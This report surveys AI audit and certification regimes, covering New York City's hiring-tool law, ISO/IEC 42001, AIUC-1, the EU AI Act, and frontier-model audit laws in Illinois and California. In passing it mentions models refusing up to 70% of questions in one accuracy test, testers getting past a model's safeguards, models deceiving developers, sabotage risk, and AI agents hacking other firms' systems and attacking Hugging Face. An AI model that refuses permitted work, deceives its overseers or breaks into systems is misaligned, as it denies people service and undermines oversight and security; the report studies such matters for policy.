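Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. The city's new commissioner for consumer and worker protection, Samuel Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the employment decision tools they use. However, most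 of the recent initiatives it mentions concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how employment decision tools affect employees.

### What a better-written law could fix

Stricter enforcement alone would probably produce more audits, but not more informative ones. An inspector who checked every employer would still have to accept pooled figures, median scores and missing data, because the rules allow them.

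The law's narrow definition of a covered tool is the easiest part to change. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers using the same software would then have the same duties. A broader definition would also make some employers pay for audits of tools that hardly affect their decisions, so lawmakers might exempt very small employers.

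Even with a better definition, employers could still quietly decide they are exempt. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before they use a covered tool, and the regulator to publish all audits in one place. Lawmakers could also require employers that claim an exemption to file a short explanation. The regulator could then check a random sample of these explanations, and a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a violation than it is now.

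Better drafting could fix only some of the data problems. The law could require employers to publish their own figures alongside any pooled ones, use the cut-off scores they apply in practice, and disclose how many applicants of unknown sex or race advanced. It could also set standards for test data. But it cannot easily make applicants reveal their race or sex. The department does not allow auditors to infer these characteristics with software. This avoids wrong guesses but rules out one way to check whether the missing applicants would change the result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors at least publish the range of possible ratios.

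Weak enforcement is only partly due to how the law is written. A new law could grant clear inspection powers and require a minimum number of checks each year, but it could not ensure that officials do those checks well. The department already had a workbook and access to technical experts, but did not make proper use of either.

Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. A pass mark would give the audit consequences, but it would also give employers another reason to hide results or adjust a tool just enough to pass. A fair tool could also fail by chance when a group is small. Illinois has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). New York City's human rights law already bans discrimination by employers, with or without AI, but a different city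 agency enforces it. A new law could require the department to send every audit with a low ratio to that agency for review.

### The case for the law as it stands

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it made employers measure something they might otherwise have ignored. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work inside companies, by making employers record outcomes, discuss what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That is only one reply, but outsiders would have trouble seeing such changes, so the small number of published audits may understate the law's effect.

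The law also made unfavourable results public. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected included a ratio below 0.8, a result that employers and vendors had little commercial reason to reveal. The lack of a pass mark may have helped, because a low ratio did not automatically make the tool illegal. The requirements are modest enough for a city to introduce while auditors are still developing their methods, and the published reports have given researchers evidence for proposing better ones.

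These are real benefits, but they do not show that the law has reduced discrimination. If employers abandon their tools, human recruiters will make more of the decisions, and they may be more or less biased than the tools. The law does not require figures on human recruiters. Wright and colleagues therefore want employers to also publish information on the alternative to the tool, so that applicants can compare the two.

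## Designing a certification scheme

A New York City audit can give an employer 23 ratios without a pass or fail result. A certificate reduces an audit to one statement, such as "certified to ISO/IEC 42001", which a buyer can understand quickly but can also easily take to mean that the certifier checked more than it did. The designers of a scheme therefore have to decide what a certificate covers, who may issue it and what ends it.

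### Products, management systems and people

If the vendor of the ranking tool wanted a product certificate, it would state that a particular version meets a criterion, such as that an applicant's sex changes the rank in at most one in a hundred pairs of applications. Employers want to know this, but the vendor's next update may make it untrue. The certifier also needs a sound test for each property it certifies, and tests of whole products are scarce. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system.

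A management-system certificate states that the vendor has suitable procedures for developing and monitoring its AI, and follows them. It can remain valid through many updates and cover a dozen tools at once. A certificate can also cover a person, such as an engineer who has passed an exam. This may help the vendor decide whom to hire, but an employer learns very little about the tool from it.

A specific certification standard, such as a numerical limit, makes products comparable but may be out of date within a year. A general one, such as a requirement to "manage bias appropriately", lasts longer, but two certifiers may apply it differently. In *AI Certification* (2021), Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues recommend building schemes around lasting governance criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes.

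### Who approves the certifiers

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Private certifiers do that, and in most countries a national body accredits them. A firm without accreditation can still sell a certificate that looks much the same, so a buyer has to check who accredited the issuer and for what kind of work.

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities designate certifiers, which EU law calls notified bodies, for particular types of system. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a list of codes for this purpose, with separate codes for systems that process images and video, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body that knows how to assess medical imaging software is therefore not automatically allowed to assess an agent.

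Brundage and colleagues similarly propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers, with several tiers and specialty endorsements. In California, a state agency will instead designate the independent verification organizations.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006, step by step

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for AI management systems. A vendor that follows it works through these steps:

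1. It chooses the scope, meaning the parts of the business and the AI systems that the management system will cover.
2. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
3. Staff assess the risks of the systems in scope against criteria that the vendor sets, and consider how the systems could affect individuals and society.
4. The vendor chooses controls to deal with the risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them, on matters such as data quality, event logs and information for users. In a "statement of applicability", the vendor records which ones it uses and why it left out the others.
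5. Staff follow the procedures and keep records.
6. The vendor audits itself, managers review the results, and staff correct what went wrong.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets rules for the certifier. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team has to know. Certification then usually goes as follows:

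1. The certifier confirms that it has the expertise and no conflict of interest. It may not sell consultancy on management systems.
2. In the first stage of the audit, it reads the vendor's documents and judges whether the vendor is ready.
3. In the second stage, it interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether practice matches the documents.
4. The vendor corrects any serious failures.
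5. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years.
6. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and audits the whole system again before the certificate expires.

The vendor chooses and pays the certifier. Ghanem and Al-Bander criticise the professional codes for treating independence as yes-or-no, and propose grading it from 0 to 3. On their scale, a separate organisation paid by the auditee gets a 2. To get a 3, the certifier needs enforceable rights of access, and someone other than the auditee has to appoint and pay it.

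### Why a certified process does not show that a product is safe

Suppose the vendor decides that sex may change the rank in up to ten pairs in a hundred. It tests the tool, finds a change in eight, records the result and releases the tool. The vendor has followed its own procedure and can get the certificate, even though an employer might want a limit of one in a hundred, which the tool far exceeds. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, because it has to suit every kind of AI system. The vendor could also leave the ranking tool out of the certificate's scope.

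ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or to use the mark in any other way that implies the product itself conforms. Software has no packaging, but a badge at the foot of a vendor's website can easily give that impression.

Assessing a manufacturer's processes can miss faults in its products, as happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's quality system under EU rules for medical devices. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. In 2010 French authorities found that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2017 that the rules then in force did not generally oblige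 a certifier to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, though it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

This was deliberate fraud, which a management-system audit is poorly suited to catch. Laboratory tests on a few implants bought on the open market would have been much more likely to catch it. The EU has since required unannounced visits to many makers of medical devices. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits of certified companies but does not mention unannounced ones.

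A management-system certificate is still useful to a buyer who understands its limits. A company that really follows ISO/IEC 42001 should avoid some of the management failures that Kim and colleagues found in their trials. An employer can ask the vendor for the scope of its certificate, the statement of applicability and the test results for the ranking tool.

### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to certifying a product. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The certifier reviews the applicant company's policies, and testers attack the agent itself, for example by trying to make it leak customers' data or invent answers. The certificate lasts a year, and the company must have the agent retested at least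 every three months to keep it.

For a customer-service agent, an auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 would look for a procedure for handling malicious instructions. Under AIUC-1, a tester sends the agent malicious instructions and records what it does. The test gives a buyer more direct evidence, but only about the agent as the company configured it at the time, and a company can change an agent many times in three months.

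AIUC also has more roles than ISO, since it writes the standard, approves the auditors and offers insurance for certified agents. As an insurer, it has a reason to want strict tests, but it also has a reason to make certification attainable, because that would attract more customers to its standard. A separate accreditation body would make it easier for outsiders to tell which incentive had more influence.

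### The EU's two routes for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. Article 43 determines whether the provider can do the assessment itself or needs a notified body.

| High-risk system | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | Provider's choice if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
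| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | Internal control |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added |

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks that the provider carries out without any outside party. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, uses its technical documentation to check whether the AI system does too, and confirms that its development process and its monitoring after release match the documentation.

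The ranking tool falls into this group. European law will therefore require much more of it than New York City does, including logs and controls on training data. But it will let the vendor judge whether the tool complies, whereas New York requires an outside auditor. A buyer in the EU could mistake the CE mark on a hiring tool for outside approval. When a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

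The Commission can move any system in the second group to the notified-body route. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

On the notified-body route, the certifier assesses both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Annex VII gives it full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this. It can ask the provider for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It gets access to the model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Casper and colleagues would probably object to leaving model access until last, since some faults are hard to suspect without first looking inside the model.

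The provider can normally choose any notified body, but it must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another one. It therefore cannot apply to several at once and keep the most favourable decision. It can still choose the body it expects to be most lenient, as factories in Gujarat could before the experiment. When police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

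The 2026 amendment also limits this choice for some other systems. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform, the Commission is generally responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. It delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw the delegation at once if the work is poor. The provider still pays the fee, but the notified body must also satisfy the Commission.

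The amendment confirms that adding AI to a regulated product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they can still do so, provided they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendment also moved machinery out of this part of the Act. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

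### The missing standards and the new dates

A harmonised standard is a European standard that turns legal requirements into technical ones. Article 43 depends heavily on such standards, and most of those for AI do not exist yet. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them together. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

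The first was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It helps a provider show that its organisation complies, but a maker of emotion-recognition software also needs standards for the system itself before it can choose internal control instead of a notified body.

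The other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026, as did the draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*. The logging standard is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took to cite EN 18286, providers will have about three months to apply it before the first deadline.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on delayed AI standards that get a positive result at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When a standard skips the vote, the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. A provider could therefore earn the presumption of conformity by following a standard that the drafters already plan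 to correct.

Outsiders also have trouble following how technical committees draft the standards. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because the committees in effect decide much of what "safe enough" means in European law.

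The amendment postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the systems in the first two rows of the table, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

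Systems already on the market get a much longer exemption. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of its ranking tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares vendors from reworking old products but also gives them a reason to put off improvements that would count as a significant change.

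### How long a certificate lasts and what ends it

A short certificate costs the company more in repeat audits, while a long one leaves more time for the product to change. *Article 44* of the AI Act allows up to four years for the stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products, with renewal after a reassessment. AIUC-1 makes a very different choice:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU notified body |
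|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The company's management of AI | An AI agent | A high-risk system and its provider's quality management |
| Outside tests of the system | Not required | At the start, then at least quarterly | If the provider's own tests are inadequate |
| Longest validity | Three years | One year | Four or five years |

Four years is longer than most AI products stay the same, so it matters a great deal which changes end a certificate early. Davis and colleagues describe the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. One cause was a change to the aircraft's control software that went into service without adequate review, even though aviation has some of the strictest certification in any industry.

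Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. A provider with a certificate must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body, rather than the provider, then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate, but it can only do so if the provider reports the change. Davis and colleagues add that it is unclear how much a company can modify someone else's system before taking on legal obligations of its own.

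If a system keeps learning after release, its provider can describe the changes in advance. The maker of a face-recognition system might state in its documentation that it will retrain the system every month on images from new cameras, and release each update only if false matches stay below one in 100,000. If the notified body accepts the plan, the monthly updates do not count as substantial modifications, but switching to a different model would. This is a sensible way to certify a changing product because the notified body approves the limits once and can later check the records against them.

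If a certified system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body can set a deadline for correcting it. If the provider misses the deadline, the notified body has to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, depending on how serious the problem is. It has to give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the suspension of a management system certificate should last no more than six months in most cases, after which the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

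A certifier may turn out to be incompetent. When a notified body loses its designation, the national authority must assess the effect on the certificates the body issued and report within three months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The authority must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

Suspending or withdrawing a certificate helps buyers only if they hear about it. Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* reproduces the rule that notified bodies must tell the national authority which certificates they have issued, refused, suspended or withdrawn. A vendor whose certificate is suspended may still have the old PDF on its website. A scheme for buyers therefore needs a public register showing each certificate's current status and the version of the system it covers.

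### When a certificate informs a buyer

Even a valid certificate can mislead buyers if the wrong companies apply for it. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 ranking tools on the market are sound, meaning they meet the criterion. If all 1,000 apply, and the audit passes 95% of the sound tools and 30% of the unsound ones, it certifies 570 sound tools and 120 unsound ones. A certified tool then has an 83% chance of being sound, compared with 60% for a tool picked at random from the market.

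Now suppose certification is voluntary. Vendors with a good reputation see little need for it, so only 40% of the sound tools are submitted. Vendors of unsound tools have more to gain from a certificate and submit 80% of them. The certifier wants repeat business, so it passes 80% of the unsound tools it sees. It certifies 228 sound tools and 256 unsound ones, so only 47% of certified tools are sound. Because 72% of the uncertified tools are sound, a buyer would do better to avoid the certified ones.

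Changing one assumption at a time shows that it takes both problems to produce this result:

| Who applies | Unsound applicants that pass | Sound among certified tools | Sound among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 30% | 83% | 10% |
| All tools | 80% | 64% | 27% |
| 40% of sound, 80% of unsound | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| 40% of sound, 80% of unsound | 80% | 47% | 72% |

A certificate is evidence that a tool is sound only if sound tools are more likely to get one than unsound tools are. Each probability is the share of tools that apply multiplied by the share of applicants that pass. In the last row, this gives 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% for sound tools and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% for unsound ones. With the other figures unchanged, a certificate becomes evidence that a tool is unsound once the audit passes more than 47.5% of the unsound applicants.

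If the law requires certification before sale, every vendor has to apply, so the selection problem disappears. The certificate no longer helps buyers choose between products, since every product on the market has one, but the requirement keeps some unsound products off the market. How many it keeps off depends on how strict the audit is. Under a voluntary scheme, the certifier could publish how many applicants it rejects. If a scheme has never failed anyone, its audit is probably lenient, though it may have attracted only excellent applicants.

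### What happened with website trust seals

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) found this pattern in practice at TRUSTe, then the best-known company selling privacy seals to websites. Edelman identified which of more than 500,000 popular sites TRUSTe had certified, and compared the certifications with ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's programs had visited the sites, checked their downloads for spyware and other unwanted software, and entered new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

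By these ratings, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to misuse visitors' data. But sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which vetted applicants more strictly, were slightly more likely than others to be trustworthy.

Almost 95% of TRUSTe's certified sites were still trustworthy by the same measure, so the seal was a weak warning sign. SiteAdvisor also measured something different from what TRUSTe certified. A site could state in its privacy policy that it would share email addresses, follow that policy, and still cause a lot of spam. TRUSTe could fairly say it had never promised otherwise, but few visitors who saw the seal would have understood that. The study could not separate the two causes in the example,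 because it had no data on the sites TRUSTe had turned down.

Later evidence suggests that lax checking was at least part of the problem. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out its promised annual recertification in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

### The case for certification

Cihon and colleagues accept that certification often fails but argue that it is worth designing well. A credible certificate lets buyers see which developers spend money on responsible practices and gives other developers a reason to do the same.

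The paper draws on research into older certificates, such as those for environmental management, and identifies two common failures. Some companies obtain the certificate without carrying out the practices in their daily work, and others carry them out without achieving the scheme's goal. More frequent and less predictable checks would help with the first failure. The second requires measuring results, for instance by comparing the complaints and incidents of certified companies with those of others. The AI schemes that the paper reviewed in 2021 certified systems, people and organisations but neglected management processes, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled. It is still unknown whether companies certified to that standard cause less harm than others.

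Product-testing laboratories are a more encouraging precedent than trust seals. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, tests electrical goods for dangers such as fire and shock. Manufacturers pay for the tests, just as websites paid TRUSTe. But UL tests the product itself against a published standard, and its inspectors visit factories without warning to check that the goods on the production line still match the sample that passed. American workplace rules require a recognised laboratory to approve many kinds of equipment, and a federal agency decides which laboratories to recognise and audits them.

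Laboratories can also respond quickly to a new product. In the winter of 2015–16, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of 52 fires involving hoverboards in less than three months. UL published a safety standard for their electrical systems, and in February 2016 the commission told manufacturers and sellers that hoverboards had to meet it. That July, companies recalled about half a million of them. The regulator had a definite test to enforce within months of the first fires, whereas the EU's AI standards have taken years.

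It is hard to say how many fires the laboratories have prevented, because building codes, wiring and products improved over the same period. Their task is easier than an AI certifier's because a battery that overheats in the laboratory will also overheat in a home, and the manufacturer cannot alter it after the sale. An AI certifier could still adapt the unannounced factory visit by testing the live service through ordinary customer accounts and suspending the certificate if the results differ from those of the certified version.

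## How laws, customers and insurers secure developers' cooperation

A certifier can test a public AI service through ordinary customer accounts without asking the company. But it needs the company's cooperation to examine internal versions, read records or interview staff. No American state will require frontier developers to undergo an outside audit until 2028.

### What a company controls in a voluntary audit

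Even if the company behind the medical assistant voluntarily invites an auditor, it still makes six decisions, any of which can make an accurate audit report of little use.

| The company decides | How this can empty the audit |
|---|---|
| Whether the audit happens | It tests the assistant privately and invites the auditor only once the assistant passes. |
| Access | It provides a trial copy, so the auditor cannot confirm that the public app runs the same version. |
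| Timing | It sends the model four days before launch, so the results arrive too late to change anything. |
| Scope | It leaves out drug doses, on which its own tests went badly. |
| Staff time | The engineer who approved the release is always busy, and a lawyer answers the questions instead. |
| Publication | It publishes a favourable report and keeps an unfavourable one confidential. |

Outsiders see only the audit reports that companies release, so they cannot tell how many others exist. Medical journals had the same problem with drug trials, and since 2005 the leading journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance. A public register that listed each AI audit before it began would similarly reveal audits whose results were never published.

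### Why companies take part anyway

Customers are one reason developers agree to audits. CIO Dive reports that many businesses already have outside firms audit their AI systems, and that Bogen thinks such audits could increase trust in the technology. Developers also learn things from audits that they could not find out alone. For example, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to assess whether its models could reveal dangerous information, because much of what governments know about nuclear weapons is classified. A company may also agree to a voluntary audit in the hope of avoiding a stricter compulsory one.

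But companies that cooperate can end up worse off than those that don't. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of a California bill, notes that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from AI companies' voluntary reports. A developer that reports such an incident faces bad headlines and official questions, and looks less safe than one that had the same kind of incident but kept quiet. A developer that delays a launch by a month for an audit also gives its rivals an extra month to get ahead.

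In theory, buyers should correct this by treating silence as a bad sign. The company with the best results would publish them, the next best would follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. But in a laboratory experiment published in 2021, the economists Jin, Luca and Martin found that players often withheld poor numbers, and that the players who had to guess the missing numbers guessed too high. Silence is harder for buyers of AI to interpret, because a developer may have a good reason for it, such as security. A law that makes all large developers report the same things removes much of the penalty for being open.

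### Voluntary testing since 2023

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help to test their next models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the UK institute access for this testing.

Access improved later in 2024. The American AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, then joined the UK institute in testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Neither institute could make a company delay a launch. The institutes published their own reports, but customers could not read them until 28 days after the Claude model's launch and 13 days after o1's. The American testers had got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public.

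In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through their developer interfaces, with some safeguards switched off. Each published its findings that August. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more but made more mistakes. The freedom to publish criticism of a rival was unusual. However, the models were already public, so the tests could not affect their release, and each company knew the other was writing about it too.

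When METR, an outside organisation, reviewed Anthropic's October 2025 report on sabotage risk, it could read material that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR published its own assessment, which agreed that the risk was very low but criticised some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic had still chosen the question and most of the evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. It describes how outsiders can confirm a developer's findings, test how robust they are, or add expertise. The report is advice to developers and gives assessors no right to enter a company or publish what they find.

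US federal policy is also still voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 gave national security agencies a 30-day window to review the models most capable of cyberattacks, but no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what companies were asked to do. The accord on outside auditors that six companies signed that month also relies on self-regulation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points.

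*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but the law requires most brokers to join it and a federal regulator supervises it. An AI body without similar legal backing would depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, as existing arrangements do.

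### Illinois's audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, applies its strictest rules to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. The audit works as follows:

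1. The company publishes a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as help with a biological weapon.
2. Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the company hires an outside auditor to check whether it complies with the framework rules.
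3. The company gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published under the law. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
4. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The report must also disclose the methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.
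5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, without approval from any state body. The law also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although detailed standards for frontier AI do not yet exist.

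The access rule expressly mentions materials, but not running the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary to check whether practice matches the documents, and would be wise to write them into the contract. Officials' access is also weak, because the company only has to give them a redacted version of the report if they ask for it. The company must describe and justify its redactions, but the officials who decide whether to act may never see the most sensitive findings.

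Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that has just crossed the revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The maximum first fine is roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderate-assurance audit costs, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough one. The publication rule probably puts more pressure on companies, because customers, journalists and courts can use a critical report.

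### Compliance and safety

The main objection to SB 315 is that it has auditors check compliance more than safety, because each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this criticism of California's law, on which Illinois based its framework rules. The group argues that a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks and still comply.

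Illinois counts an event as a critical safety incident if a loss of control or a theft of model weights injures someone, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose AI agents broke into another firm's computers without hurting anyone, as in the hacking incidents of 2026, might therefore not have to report it. The yearly audit covers only the law's section on frameworks and related disclosures. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company met it.

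The objection is sound, but the audit still has value. A company must follow its framework as well as publish it, and the auditor must examine whether the senior staff responsible for it have real authority. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days, so critics can see when it weakens a promise. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the law as a move beyond self-reported compliance. An Illinois audit should be fairly good evidence of whether a developer keeps its promises, but weak evidence of whether those promises are adequate.

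To get evidence of the second kind, lawmakers would have to set minimum standards. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the US Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argues that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

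### California, New York and the plan for resident evaluators

California twice considered compulsory audits and dropped them. SB 1047 would have required them annually, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 and convened an expert group to develop a new framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). An early version of its successor, SB 53, would have required audits from 2030. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that legislators removed the clause shortly before the final vote, leaving enforcement largely dependent on whistleblowers and incident reports.

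California's SB 53 became the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, and New York amended its RAISE Act to be similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither law has an equivalent of the Illinois audit. A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would go further than all three states' laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1 (proposed) |
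|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to frontier developers with | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development |
| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit by a firm the company chooses | Evaluators whom the state assigns and places within the company |
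| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Applies from January 2027 | Applies from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Introduced on 7 December |

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would also require developers to assess catastrophic risks before using a new model internally. Its author, Bauer-Kahan, argues that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year was serious enough to require reporting under SB 53, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. AB 1 would expand the definition of a reportable incident to cover such cases. State officials could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

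Under AB 1, the company would no longer decide whether to have an outside check or who does it. An evaluator who works there all year could also see a release decision as it happens instead of reconstructing it from meeting minutes. But evaluators might come to see the company's staff as colleagues. American nuclear regulators, who station inspectors at power plants, limit each one to seven years at a site to reduce this risk. California would need a similar limit. It would also need rules on when evaluators can publish, because otherwise they might be unable to disclose what they learn.

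A companion bill, SB 27, would require monthly reports, verified by outsiders, on how developers divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risks. Both bills still have to pass the legislature, and Congress could block parts of them. The draft Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress enacted it in 2027, it could also displace the first Illinois audits, although the draft includes its own provisions for twice-yearly audits. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026.

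### What customers can demand

A customer can require an audit before buying, without waiting for a law. US federal agencies already do this for cloud security through a programme called FedRAMP, in which recognised outside firms have traditionally tested a service before agencies could use it. Amazon and Google accepted these assessments to win federal business, and agencies can use AI models through their clouds. This is good evidence that a large buyer can get companies to accept outside checks. But the assessments cover information security, so a cloud service could pass even if a model it hosts gives dangerous medical advice.

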